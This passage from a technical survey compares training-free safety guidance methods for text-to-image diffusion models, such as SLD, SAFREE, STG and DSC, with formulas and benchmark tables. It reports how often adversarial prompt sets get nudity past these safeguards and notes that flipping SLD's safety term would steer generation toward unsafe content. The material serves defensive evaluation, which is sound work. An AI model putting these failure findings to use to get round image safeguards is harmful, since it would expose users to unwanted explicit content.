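| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The paper defines the scale $\mu$ inconsistently. The formula and the pseudo-code both give $\max(1,|s_S d|)$, which is never less than 1. According to the text, however, the method clips the scale to avoid damaging the image, and raising $s_S$ only increases the number of elements set to 1. That describes $\min(1,|s_S d|)$, which caps the scale at 1.

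A numerical example for one element shows that only the cap makes sense. Take $\epsilon_u=0.10$, $\epsilon_c=0.30$ and $\epsilon_S=0.35$ with $w=7.5$ and the strong preset, leaving out momentum. The difference $d$ is −0.05, which is below the threshold, and $|s_S d|$ is 100. With the cap, $\mu=1$ and $\gamma=0.25$, so the prediction is $0.10+7.5\times(0.20-0.25)=-0.275$, compared with 1.60 under plain CFG. With the printed formula, $\mu=100$ and the prediction is about −186, for noise whose typical size is 1. The text is good evidence of what Schramowski and colleagues intended, but it doesn't prove what their released code does, so anyone who reimplements SLD should check against that code instead of copying the formula.

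The next table repeats the calculation, with the cap, for three values of the unsafe prediction. The other two predictions stay the same.

| Unsafe prediction $\epsilon_S$ | Difference $d$ | Plain CFG | Weak, medium | Strong | Max | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | −0.05 | 1.60 | −0.275 | −0.275 | −0.275 | −0.025 |
| 0.28 | 0.02 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.975 | 1.925 |

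Because $s_S$ is so large, $\mu$ is almost a switch between no push and the full push. At $s_S=2000$, a difference of 0.0005 is enough for the full push. The presets therefore differ mainly in how many elements they change, how early they start and how much momentum they add. In the max preset nearly every element passes the test, and the prediction becomes $\epsilon_u+w(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_S)$. A negative prompt with the same text gives $\epsilon_S+w(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_S)$, which differs only in its first term. Schramowski and colleagues also found that, in the images, the max preset often behaved much like a negative prompt.

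### The I2P prompts

To test SLD, Schramowski and colleagues built Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of prompts covering seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each of 26 related keywords, such as "bullying" or "vandalism", they took the prompts of the top 250 images on Lexica, a gallery of Stable Diffusion images. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained.

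Lexica's search compares the keyword with the images rather than the prompt text, so many I2P prompts look harmless. An automatic toxicity scorer marked only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for bad words would miss most of the set. A prompt's toxicity also hardly predicted whether its images would be inappropriate.

I2P measures how often a model produces disturbing images for prompts that real people wrote without trying to defeat a safeguard. The researchers selected prompts whose images had already matched words like "suffering", so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Those images came from Stable Diffusion, so the prompts may be an easier test for a model that responds to them differently.

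### The original results

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. They counted NudeNet's flags only for exposed genitalia. Separately, they measured FID and CLIP distance on 30,000 images generated from ordinary captions in COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. A lower CLIP distance means the image matches its prompt better.

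| Setting | All of I2P | Sexual | Violence | Shocking | FID | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 39% | 35% | 43% | 52% | 14.43 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt | 18% | 12% | 24% | 28% | not reported | not reported |
| SLD weak | 29% | 23% | 36% | 41% | 15.81 | 0.75 |
| SLD medium | 19% | 14% | 23% | 30% | 16.90 | 0.75 |
| SLD strong | 13% | 9% | 17% | 20% | 18.28 | 0.76 |
| SLD max | 9% | 6% | 14% | 13% | 18.76 | 0.76 |

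The negative prompt suppressed inappropriate content less well than SLD's strong and max presets, as well as the medium preset, and much better than the weak one. The paper's conclusion that negative prompts suppress such content less well than SLD therefore holds only for the two strongest presets. The results don't include FID for the negative prompt, so they don't show which method damages images less for the same reduction in inappropriate content. SLD has a clearer advantage in control, since a negative prompt always changes the whole picture.

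The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that Q16's false-alarm rate is about as high as the total rate measured for the max preset. If the classifiers flag 9% of safe images and miss no inappropriate ones, the true rates would be about 33% without a safeguard, 10% with the negative prompt and 4% with the strong preset. This calculation assumes that the max preset leaves no inappropriate images, but the test was meant to measure how many it leaves.

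An average also hides prompts that often produce flagged images. For a user who tries 25 I2P prompts, the estimated share of flagged images for the worst prompt was 96% without a safeguard, 72% with the strong preset and 60% with the max preset. False alarms inflate this figure even more than the average, because it is based on only the worst prompt.

SLD did moderate damage to ordinary images, raising FID by 30% at the max preset compared with no safeguard. Crowdworkers compared SLD's images with the originals on the DrawBench prompts and rated SLD's image equal or better in quality for 62% to 64% of the pairs. Schramowski and colleagues read this as a slight preference for SLD, but that holds only if workers were indifferent on fewer than about a quarter of the pairs, since they preferred the original on the remaining 36% to 38%. The paper's appendix does describe a shift from indifference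 towards SLD as the presets got stronger, perhaps because the stronger ones produced more cheerful pictures, such as happy pets.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed sexual images from its training data, still had a rate of 29% on the sexual prompts and 40% on all of I2P. SLD's max preset lowered these rates to 5% and 10%.

### How the same method fares in 2026

SLD now serves mostly as a baseline. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tested it on the same Stable Diffusion 1.4, but with prompts researchers had designed to produce nudity despite safeguards. An attack counted as successful if NudeNet's confidence that the image contained nudity was above 0.6.

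| Test | No safeguard | SLD |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, attack success | 79.7% | 48.1% |
| UnlearnDiff, attack success | 80.9% | 62.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion, attack success | 96.2% | 88.1% |
| CoPro, seven unsafe categories, average rate | 22.3% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary captions, FID | 25.04 | 36.47 |
| Ordinary captions, CLIP score | 31.38 | 29.28 |

On MMA-Diffusion, SLD stopped hardly any attacks. SAFREE, a later safeguard that filters the prompt's text representation, had a lower attack success rate than SLD on all three nudity sets and barely changed FID. Even on CoPro, which was not a test of adversarial nudity, SLD cut the rate by only a quarter, about as much as its weak preset had on I2P. SLD also raised FID by 46%, more than in the original tests, though the sampler and the number of images were different.

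The paper attributes the failures to SLD's use of one unsafe text for everything. The prediction $\epsilon_S$ defines what to avoid, detects it in the current image and supplies the direction of the push. This works when the unsafe content is explicit, but fails when the harmful and harmless parts of an image are hard to separate. The formula suggests another reason. Once the scale reaches its cap, SLD subtracts a fixed amount in the direction of the unsafe text, and only a few of that text's 20 terms concern nudity. If a prompt pulls towards nudity more strongly than the unsafe text does, part of that pull remains, and CFG multiplies it by $w$.

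SLD also transfers only partly to other kinds of generator. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *ScaleErasure* to Infinity-2B, which predicts an image at increasing resolutions instead of using diffusion. On the 931 sexual prompts of I2P, NudeNet found 1,042 exposed body parts without a safeguard, 744 with SLD's medium preset and 474 with the strong one. Their own method left 182, though the medium preset best preserved the structure of the original images. Neither preset did much to remove a copyrighted character such as Pikachu, so a subtraction that reduces nudity may not remove a specific character.

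### Who writes the list

Schramowski and colleagues based the 20 terms on content policies such as the one for DALL-E. The text is easy to edit, and the developer who deploys the system decides what it contains. Schramowski and colleagues recognize that the same method could be used to censor a model's output, so they urge anyone using SLD to state publicly which content it suppresses. Reversing the sign of the safety term would steer a model towards the unsafe content instead.

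Training data also affects what counts as inappropriate, though less visibly than the list. How the model interprets "obscene gestures" depends on its training captions, which came mostly from the English-speaking web. Q16, which classified the results, learned from photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to praiseworthy. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that people differ on what is inappropriate, and that the model may reflect the attitudes of the groups in its training data.

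Safe Latent Diffusion's weak preset suppressed nudity in clearly pornographic images but often left it in oil paintings, which an adult artist might want and a parent might not. The medium preset tended to add a bikini, and the stronger ones added more clothing, up to something like a dress. An unsafe rate would count a clothed Venus as a safe image rather than an error, even though the prompt asked for a nude painting that many museums would hang.

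Medical images should be at least as vulnerable. The list includes blood, bodily fluids, nudity and suffering, and a photograph of a wound or a drawing for a breast examination needs to show some of these. The formula only compares numbers in three predictions, so it can't take an image's purpose into account. The tests above give no results for medical prompts, and FID on everyday captions would hardly change even if medical images were damaged. Measuring the damage would take a set of legitimate medical and artistic prompts, with people judging whether the safeguard had removed something the image needed.

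## Benchmark tests of later safeguards that leave the weights unchanged

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) often fails against prompts that researchers wrote to defeat safeguards, so developers of later training-free safeguards have tried intervening at other points. Some methods change the vectors that the text encoder makes from the prompt. Others move the partly denoised image away from unsafe examples, or examine each denoising step before choosing a correction.

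### Filtering the prompt's embedding

SAFREE, from Jaehong Yoon and colleagues, does most of its work before sampling starts. The text encoder turns each token, a word or part of one, into a vector called an embedding. SAFREE also encodes a list of unsafe terms. Their embeddings span a subspace, which contains every vector one can build by scaling and adding them, and SAFREE removes the part of a token's embedding that lies in it. With the unsafe embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C$, a token embedding $e$ becomes

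$$e' = e - C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top e$$

SAFREE does this only to tokens that seem to carry the unsafe meaning. It finds them by masking each token in turn and measuring how far the masked prompt lies from the unsafe subspace. If masking a token noticeably increases the distance, that token contributed to the unsafe meaning. The filtered prompt then replaces the original in CFG. The filter stays the same throughout sampling, and a schedule determines which denoising steps use it.

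As with SLD, the result depends on who writes the list. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) uses a 17-term nudity list that includes "sexual orientation", which could weaken harmless prompts about gay couples.

Nguyen and Patel (2025) argue in *CGCE* that SAFREE's projection suits CLIP, the text encoder of early Stable Diffusion models, because CLIP tends to represent distinct features as separate directions. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also use T5, an encoder whose token embeddings absorb much of the meaning of their neighbours. Suppose embeddings have two values and the first measures nudity. If "naked" is (0.9, 0.2) and "woman" is (0.3, 0.8) in the same prompt, SAFREE may flag only "naked" and change it to (0, 0.2), leaving the 0.3 in "woman". When Nguyen and Patel forced SAFREE to project every token,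 it still removed the nudity only partly, for example by adding some clothing.

### Following a classifier through the embedding

Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG) changes the embedding during sampling, in response to the image that is forming. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from a safety function $g$ that scores a clean image. For nudity, $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidences for exposed body parts. For violence, it is minus the CLIP score between the image and a text describing violence. A guided step goes as follows:

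1. Run the network on $x_t$ with the prompt embedding $c$ and compute the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$.
2. Score $\hat x_0$ with $g$. If it is safe enough, continue with an ordinary step.
3. Otherwise, backpropagate through the classifier and the diffusion network to find how $g$ changes with $c$, and update the embedding: $c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat x_0(x_t,c))$.
4. Denoise $x_t$ with the new embedding.

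This resembles the gradient guidance used with rewards, but the gradient moves the text instead of the image. Na and colleagues show that for a small step size $\rho$, changing the embedding adds this term to the score:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\big\{\rho\,\nabla_c g^\top\,\nabla_c\log p(x_t|c)\big\}$$

The term favours images that become more probable when the text changes in the safer direction. Since the term includes the model's own likelihood, a classifier's mistakes should do less damage than when its gradient acts on the image directly. A two-dimensional experiment supports this. When the safety function ranked samples correctly but had the wrong shape, direct guidance pushed samples well away from the true safe distribution, while STG kept them closer. However, the condition in that experiment was the mean of the distribution, which favours steering through the condition.

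On 95 Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, NudeNet found nudity in 92% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images without a safeguard. The rate was 64% with SAFREE, 24% with SLD and between 8% and 21% with STG. Part of STG's advantage comes from steering by NudeNet, the same detector that scores the results, though Na and colleagues also report results with a different nudity classifier. STG also did well on their violence test, which is more independent because STG steers with CLIP and GPT-4o rates the images.

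STG is slower and uses more memory. A batch of four images took 15.8 seconds without a safeguard, 23.2 with SAFREE and between 23.9 and 50.8 with STG, depending on how often STG updated the embedding. Memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes with STG. Half-precision arithmetic halved the memory use with almost no loss of safety.

### Moving the image away from unsafe examples

Safe Denoiser, from Mingyu Kim and colleagues, uses a set of unsafe examples to change the denoising path itself. A simple property of averages explains why this can work. Since $\hat x_0$ is an average over possible clean images, it splits into a safe part and an unsafe part. Let $u$ be the probability that the image behind $x_t$ is unsafe. Then $\hat x_0$ equals $(1-u)$ times the average safe image plus $u$ times the average unsafe one, and rearranging gives

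$$\hat x_{\text{safe}} = \hat x_0 + \frac{u}{1-u}\,\big(\hat x_0-\hat x_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

If $u=0.2$ and one value of the estimate is 0.3 where the unsafe average is 0.9, the corrected value is $0.3-0.25\times0.6=0.15$. The 0.25 is $u/(1-u)$, a factor that Koulischer and colleagues also derived for negative prompts. The unsafe average can be estimated from a set of example images, with more weight on those most likely to have produced $x_t$. But nobody knows $u$ exactly, and the examples cover only harms that someone has collected.

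Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), also from Mingyu Kim and colleagues, treats negative guidance more generally, as a push away from unsafe content, with a strength that varies over time. Kim and colleagues observed that image quality suffers when the push lasts too long. Both methods can run on top of SAFREE.

### Choosing a correction at every step

*Decoupled Safety Control*, the October 2026 paper that attributed SLD's failures to its single unsafe text, proposes a control procedure (DSC) that can run on top of SLD or SAFREE. At each denoising step, the original safeguard runs as usual, and DSC decides whether to add a further correction.

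With SAFREE, DSC compares three noise predictions: for the original prompt, for the filtered prompt and for the empty text. The difference between the first two represents what the filter removed, and the difference between the last two represents the content to keep. DSC then chooses among three options, which the paper calls routes:

- **Suppress** adds the whole correction.
- **Balance** first takes out part of the correction that would damage the content to keep.
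- **Release** adds nothing, so the original safeguard acts alone.

DSC checks each of the first two routes against fixed thresholds before using it. The direction the route protects must point roughly the same way as the content to keep, and the cosine between the correction and that protected direction must be at most 0.56. If the route provides a map of where it acts, the correction must also cover at least 8% of the latent or the tokens. If both routes pass, DSC picks the one whose correction lines up better with the unsafe content. If neither passes, it releases.

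The balance route works much like the projection in APG. Write $v$ for the proposed correction and $h$ for the protected direction. DSC uses

$$v-\frac{\cos(v,h)}{0.56}\,\frac{\langle v,h\rangle}{\|h\|^2}\,h$$

If $v=(0.95,\,0.30)$ and $h=(0,1)$, their cosine is about 0.3. DSC removes 54% of the component of $v$ along $h$, which leaves (0.95, 0.14). It then rescales the correction by a factor between 0.94 and 1.22 for SAFREE and starts to fade it out after 72% of the steps.

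DSC is meant for images in which harmful and harmless content are hard to separate. But when the two overlap too much for either of its active routes, DSC adds nothing, so the most entangled cases get only the original safeguard's protection.

### The October 2026 comparison

The paper tested all methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. It used nudity prompts from three sets, 79 from Ring-A-Bell, 116 from UnlearnDiff and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion, and scored the images with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6. It computed FID and CLIP score using 10,000 ordinary captions. The last two rows show the erasure methods ESD and RECE for comparison.

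| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SLD + DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 | 30.36 |
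| SAFREE + DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 | 30.36 |
| ESD | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.38 | 30.59 |
| RECE | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.94 | 30.29 |

SAFREE with DSC had the lowest attack success rate on two of the three sets, and SLD with DSC had the lowest on UnlearnDiff. The gap between DSC and SGF is well established only on MMA-Diffusion, where the 95% confidence intervals with SAFREE are 14.5% to 19.0% for DSC and 39.2% to 45.4% for SGF. On Ring-A-Bell, the rates of 2.5% and 5.1% correspond to two and four images if each prompt produced one.

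The quality scores are less clear. An ideal safeguard would leave images from ordinary captions unchanged. With SAFREE and DSC together, FID was better than with no safeguard, but the CLIP score fell by about one point, so the images changed and matched their captions slightly less well. DSC added only 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's 4.9 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100.

Unlike most papers in this field, this one includes human ratings. Five doctoral students labelled 1,000 MMA-Diffusion images per method without knowing which method had produced each image. They marked 13.1% as unsafe with SAFREE and DSC, and 47.9% with SAFREE and SGF, a larger gap than the one measured with NudeNet.

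On CoPro's seven unsafe categories, DSC cut SAFREE's average unsafe rate by 42% according to the automatic scorer (from 15.3% to 8.8%), but by only 18% according to human raters (from 13.0% to 10.7%). The improvement beyond nudity may therefore be smaller than the automatic scores suggest.

DSC's five stages worked best together. When the researchers replaced any one of them with SAFREE's default behaviour, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 16.7% to between 39.4% and 49.2%. Removing the control over strength and timing raised it the most. The paper came without code, so other groups would have to rebuild the method from its description to check these results.

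### Steering one region or stopping early

STG and DSC can't identify which part of a picture is unsafe. Kil and colleagues address this with example-based spatial guidance. A developer first lists several kinds of unsafe content within a category, each with keywords, optional example images and a safe alternative, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". During sampling, the guidance switches on once the prompt steers the image in roughly the same direction as the unsafe category would. Attention maps then show which regions match each kind of unsafe content, and the sampler steers only those regions away from it and towards its safe alternative.

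Kil and colleagues tested spatial guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 60 I2P prompts in each of seven categories, and scored the images with their vision-language judge. The average share of images that were relevant and free of full violations was 35.0% without a safeguard, 54.5% with SAFREE and 73.6% with spatial guidance. When one system had to suppress all seven categories at once, the rate was 41.9% for SAFREE and 73.1% for spatial guidance. Running the guidance at every step, without the switch, did worse on safety (63.8%) and lowered the CLIP score.

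Another option is to stop an unsafe image before it is finished, but decoding every partial result for a classifier takes a lot of computation. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the decoder with a linear map that turns a latent into a rough 128-by-128-pixel picture. A hundred pairs of latents and images are enough to fit this map. A filter then removes fine-grained noise, and a classifier trained on clean images first and noisier ones later determines whether to stop.

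Each diffusion model needs its own linear map, but all the models share one classifier. Across nine models, Yang and colleagues report an F1 score for FlowGuard more than 30% above existing detectors. The linear map cut the time to produce the pictures from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by over 97%. FlowGuard saves computation on blocked images but, like a safety checker, doesn't repair them.

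### One safeguard, several results

Most of the papers that introduce these methods compare them with SAFREE, so SAFREE's results show how much the outcome depends on who runs the test. The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images scored as unsafe, without a safeguard and with SAFREE.

| Prompt set | *Decoupled Safety Control* (NudeNet, threshold 0.6) | Nguyen and Patel (NudeNet, threshold 0.45) | Kil and colleagues (vision-language judge, full violations) |
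|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 79.7% → 27.8% | 97.2% → 74.7% | 50.6% → 11.4% |
| UnlearnDiff | 80.9% → 35.3% | 97.2% → 81.0% | 33.1% → 4.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 96.2% → 60.1% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 63.8% → 20.2% |

On Ring-A-Bell, SAFREE cut the rate by 65% in the first test, 23% in the second, 77% in the third, and 30% according to Na and colleagues' figures. The NudeNet threshold can't explain all of these differences, because on MMA-Diffusion the stricter threshold of 0.6 gave the higher rates. The teams also used different numbers of prompts from the same sets, and may have used different versions or labels of the detector.

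Results for add-ons also differ between tests. In the October paper, SGF lowered SAFREE's rate on MMA-Diffusion by 18 points. In Kil and colleagues' test, it lowered full violations only from 20.2% to 18.6%, and Safe Denoiser raised them to 23.7%. On P4D, another nudity set, both add-ons made SAFREE slightly worse.

In each of these papers, the team's own method does best on most measures. Each team chose the settings and ran competing methods on prompts, models or scorers that those methods' developers may never have tried. The results may still be right, but no independent team has yet compared the newest methods under identical conditions. Most of the evidence concerns nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The attack prompts are fixed sets that predate the newest safeguards, so the results don't measure how well a safeguard holds up against an attacker who adapts to it.

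### FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and video

Some of the assumptions behind these methods don't hold for newer image models. FLUX.1 dev is guidance-distilled, meaning it learned to output the guided prediction in one pass. It doesn't run a separate unconditional prediction, so there is nowhere to insert a negative prompt or SLD's safety term in the usual way.

Nguyen and Patel tested SAFREE on FLUX.1 dev and found that it gave little protection. The attack success rate fell from 55.2% to 53.9% on MMA-Diffusion and from 97.2% to 87.9% on Ring-A-Bell. On Stable Diffusion 3, SAFREE lowered the MMA-Diffusion rate from 25.2% to 5.9%. Without the negative prompt that SAFREE also uses on that model, the rate fell only to 21.6%, so most of the benefit came from the negative prompt.

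Their own method, CGCE, trains a small classifier on 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept. If the classifier flags a prompt, CGCE moves the prompt's embedding against the classifier's gradient until the classifier no longer detects the concept. On FLUX.1 dev, this lowered the rate to 0.7% on Ring-A-Bell and 1.5% on MMA-Diffusion. The T5 version of the classifier flagged 11.3% of 30,000 harmless captions, which CGCE would have altered, although Nguyen and Patel stress that harmless prompts pass through unchanged.

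Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, steer the network's internal activations instead. They cache the differences between activations for paired safe and harmful prompts and train a sparse autoencoder on them, a small network that represents each difference with a few active features. During sampling, the method, SafeDIG, shifts the activations at one chosen layer towards the safe side or away from the harmful features. They generated ten images per I2P prompt and counted an image as unsafe if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it:

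| Model and measure | No safeguard | SAFREE | Erasing (weights edited) | SafeDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev, unsafe images | 24.7% | 30.1% | 23.1% | 11.5% |
| FLUX.1 dev, prompts with at least one unsafe image | 54.0% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 38.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, unsafe images | 45.7% | 36.8% | 35.9% | 25.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, prompts with at least one unsafe image | 77.8% | 67.0% | 64.8% | 55.4% |

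SAFREE made FLUX worse and Stable Diffusion 3.5 better. This fits Nguyen and Patel's finding about the negative prompt, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 still accepts one. Even with SafeDIG, a user who generates ten images from an I2P prompt on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would get at least one flagged image more than half the time, though some of the flags would be false alarms.

STG also works on newer models, but stronger settings change the images more. On violent Ring-A-Bell prompts, the share of FLUX images that GPT-4o judged safe rose from 11% to 70% at the strongest setting. Similarity to the original images fell from 0.85 at the weakest setting to 0.60 at the strongest. FID and CLIP score on ordinary captions barely changed.

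For video, Nguyen and Patel report the share of generated frames with nudity on a set of prompts called Gen. T2VU, which edits the weights, is the erasure method:

| Video model | No safeguard | SAFREE | T2VU | CGCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 59.9% | 29.8% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 28.1% | 16.4% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 36.4% | 23.6% | 10.6% | 3.0% |

SAFREE helps more on these models than on FLUX, but both alternatives beat it. Counting unsafe frames can understate how often viewers would see unsafe content. If clips had 49 frames, each unsafe clip had five unsafe frames, and 3% of all frames were unsafe, about 29% of clips would be unsafe. These video results cover only sexual content, and none of the studies here tests a safeguard on audio.

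### When guidance meets a model with an erased concept

Shin and colleagues found that adding a training-free safeguard to a model that has already undergone erasure often gives little extra protection. They used DUO, which fine-tunes on pairs of unsafe and safe images, to edit Stable Diffusion 1.4 at four different strengths. They then added SLD's medium preset or SAFREE and generated images for 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts. The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet found no nudity.

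| Strength of editing | DUO alone | + SLD | + SAFREE | + repaired SLD | + repaired SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Strong | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Light | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| Lightest | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |

SLD's push almost disappears after erasure because it is proportional to the difference between the predictions for the unsafe text and the empty text. Erasure teaches the network to stop responding to words such as "nudity", so the two predictions become nearly the same. But the network can still produce nudity from other embeddings, which the attack prompts reach. SAFREE has a related problem, since it filters out what resembles the listed words, but those words no longer lead to unsafe images after erasure.

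In SLD or SAFREE, Shin and colleagues' fix replaces the list of words describing the unsafe concept with an embedding. They search for the embedding that the edited model still associates with a set of unsafe images. The search takes about 15 minutes per model on an Nvidia RTX 3090, and an embedding from one DUO version also worked on the other three.

The repaired methods also changed the images more. With the lightest editing, similarity to the original model's images fell from 0.80 for DUO alone to 0.71 with repaired SLD and 0.63 with repaired SAFREE. Some drop in similarity is inevitable because the original images contained the nudity the safeguard is meant to remove. The repair also requires a collection of harmful images.

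The paper's title overstates the finding. On 150 violent prompts with the lightest editing, Q16 classified 18.7% of images as safe with DUO alone, 58.0% with SLD added and 57.3% with SAFREE added, so ordinary guidance helped a great deal. Guidance lowered the safe rate only with the strongest editing, and then only slightly. Violence covers many kinds of image, and light fine-tuning probably leaves much of the network's response to violent words intact. The experiments also used only one erasure method. Na and colleagues added safeguards to DUO models too, and STG improved protection against violence more than the other training-free methods did. This makes sense because STG steers using a classifier's output on the image and doesn't depend on the network's response to unsafe words.

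### Erasure compared on cost and side effects

Erasure adds no computation per image, but it requires editing the model first, and usually again for every new concept. Training-free methods can change their target immediately but slow down every image. Na and colleagues found that SAFREE added 1.9 seconds per image. At that rate, an erasure that took an hour of computing on the same hardware would save computing time overall after about 2,000 images.

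Nguyen and Patel tested both kinds of method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with FID and CLIP score from 30,000 ordinary captions:

| Method | Changes weights? | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 97.2% | 63.6% | 97.2% | 16.79 | 31.31 |
| ESD | Yes | 56.8% | 9.2% | 73.9% | 15.98 | 30.42 |
| MACE | Yes | 5.6% | 4.1% | 66.2% | 15.14 | 29.33 |
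| STEREO | Yes | 4.2% | 7.9% | 28.2% | 17.98 | 30.16 |
| SLD, max preset | No | 64.2% | 35.6% | 21.8% | 26.63 | 29.20 |
| SAFREE | No | 74.7% | 44.7% | 81.0% | 19.55 | 30.69 |
| CGCE | No | 3.9% | 1.9% | 27.5% | 16.10 | 31.03 |

Here the erasure methods generally stopped more attacks than SLD and SAFREE and worsened FID less, even though they alter the model permanently. In the October paper's table, however, SAFREE is ahead of ESD on every measure. Kil and colleagues compared images with those of the original model, so their FID directly measures how much a safeguard changes ordinary pictures. Among the methods named here, ESD changed them least, with an FID of 4.9, followed by Kil and colleagues' own spatial guidance at 6.3, SAFREE at 9.0, and the erasure methods RECE and UCE at 10.3 and 11.5. Side effects therefore depend more on the particular method than on whether it edits the weights.

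SAFREE's side effects are clearest when it suppresses an artist's style. Nguyen and Patel tested it on Van Gogh's style and measured how much images changed from the originals. Images in Van Gogh's style changed by 0.42, and those in other artists' styles by almost as much, 0.38. For ESD the figures were 0.39 and 0.23. CGCE left images in the other styles unchanged because its classifier did not flag those prompts.

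## Comparisons of safety in slow models and their distilled, few-step versions

Most safeguard tests so far used models that take 20 to 50 denoising steps. Many people now run faster versions made by distillation, which trains a student network to do in fewer passes what a slower teacher network does. Distillation changes the predictions that safety guidance works with, and it can change how often a model produces unsafe images without that guidance.

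### Guidance distillation and few-step distillation

Guidance distillation removes the second pass that CFG needs. Black Forest Labs used it to distill FLUX.1 dev from its closed FLUX.1 Pro model. FLUX.1 dev takes the guidance scale as an extra input and still runs 50 steps by default.

Few-step distillation reduces the number of sampling steps, usually to one to four. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to match the guided output of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and to fool a second network that tries to recognize generated images. FLUX.1 schnell comes from a related method that works on latents, but Black Forest Labs has not disclosed its teacher. These students copy a guided teacher, so one guidance strength becomes part of their weights. Ziv and Sharif (2026) call this guidance "bake-in" in *Haste Makes Waste?*.

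The number of network passes shows what each kind of distillation saves, and what a safeguard would add back:

| Model | Steps | Passes per image | With a negative prompt | With Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28 | 56 | 56 | 84 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A negative prompt adds no computation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which already runs ordinary CFG. On the other three models, a negative prompt doubles the computation and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) triples it. Twelve passes are still few, so the added computation alone would not rule out safety guidance on a few-step model.

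### What happens to the safety term

A more serious problem is that safety guidance needs a usable unconditional prediction. SLD subtracts the difference between the model's predictions for an unsafe text and an empty text. Few-step training doesn't directly optimize the empty-text prediction, which changes only because it shares weights with the prompted one.

Ziv and Sharif measured this difference for the word "nudity" on 1,000 noised photographs. The differences in Turbo and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a cosine similarity of only 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. The similarity between FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.1 dev was 0.07. The differences were also longer in the distilled models, by a factor of up to 3.9 for Turbo and about 5 for schnell.

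Built-in guidance explains the length of the difference better than its direction. If the prompted prediction already includes guidance at scale $w$ and the empty-text prediction has not changed, guidance makes the difference $w$ times as long without changing its direction. Ziv and Sharif tested this on FLUX.1 dev, which accepts the scale as an input. Raising it from 1 to 3.5 lengthened the difference from 17.8 to 64.1, a factor of 3.6, but hardly changed its similarity to schnell's difference, which went from 0.055 to 0.068. SLD on a few-step student would therefore push harder than its settings imply, and in a direction largely unrelated to the slow model's. That direction might still reduce nudity in the student, but these measurements can't show whether it does.

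The last problem is the number of steps. All of SLD's presets except max have warm-ups longer than four steps, so they never switch on in a four-step sampler. One could shorten the warm-up in proportion, but the medium preset's ten steps out of 50 would still take up about one step out of four, and in a few-step model the first step decides much of the image.

### Unsafe rates of teachers and students

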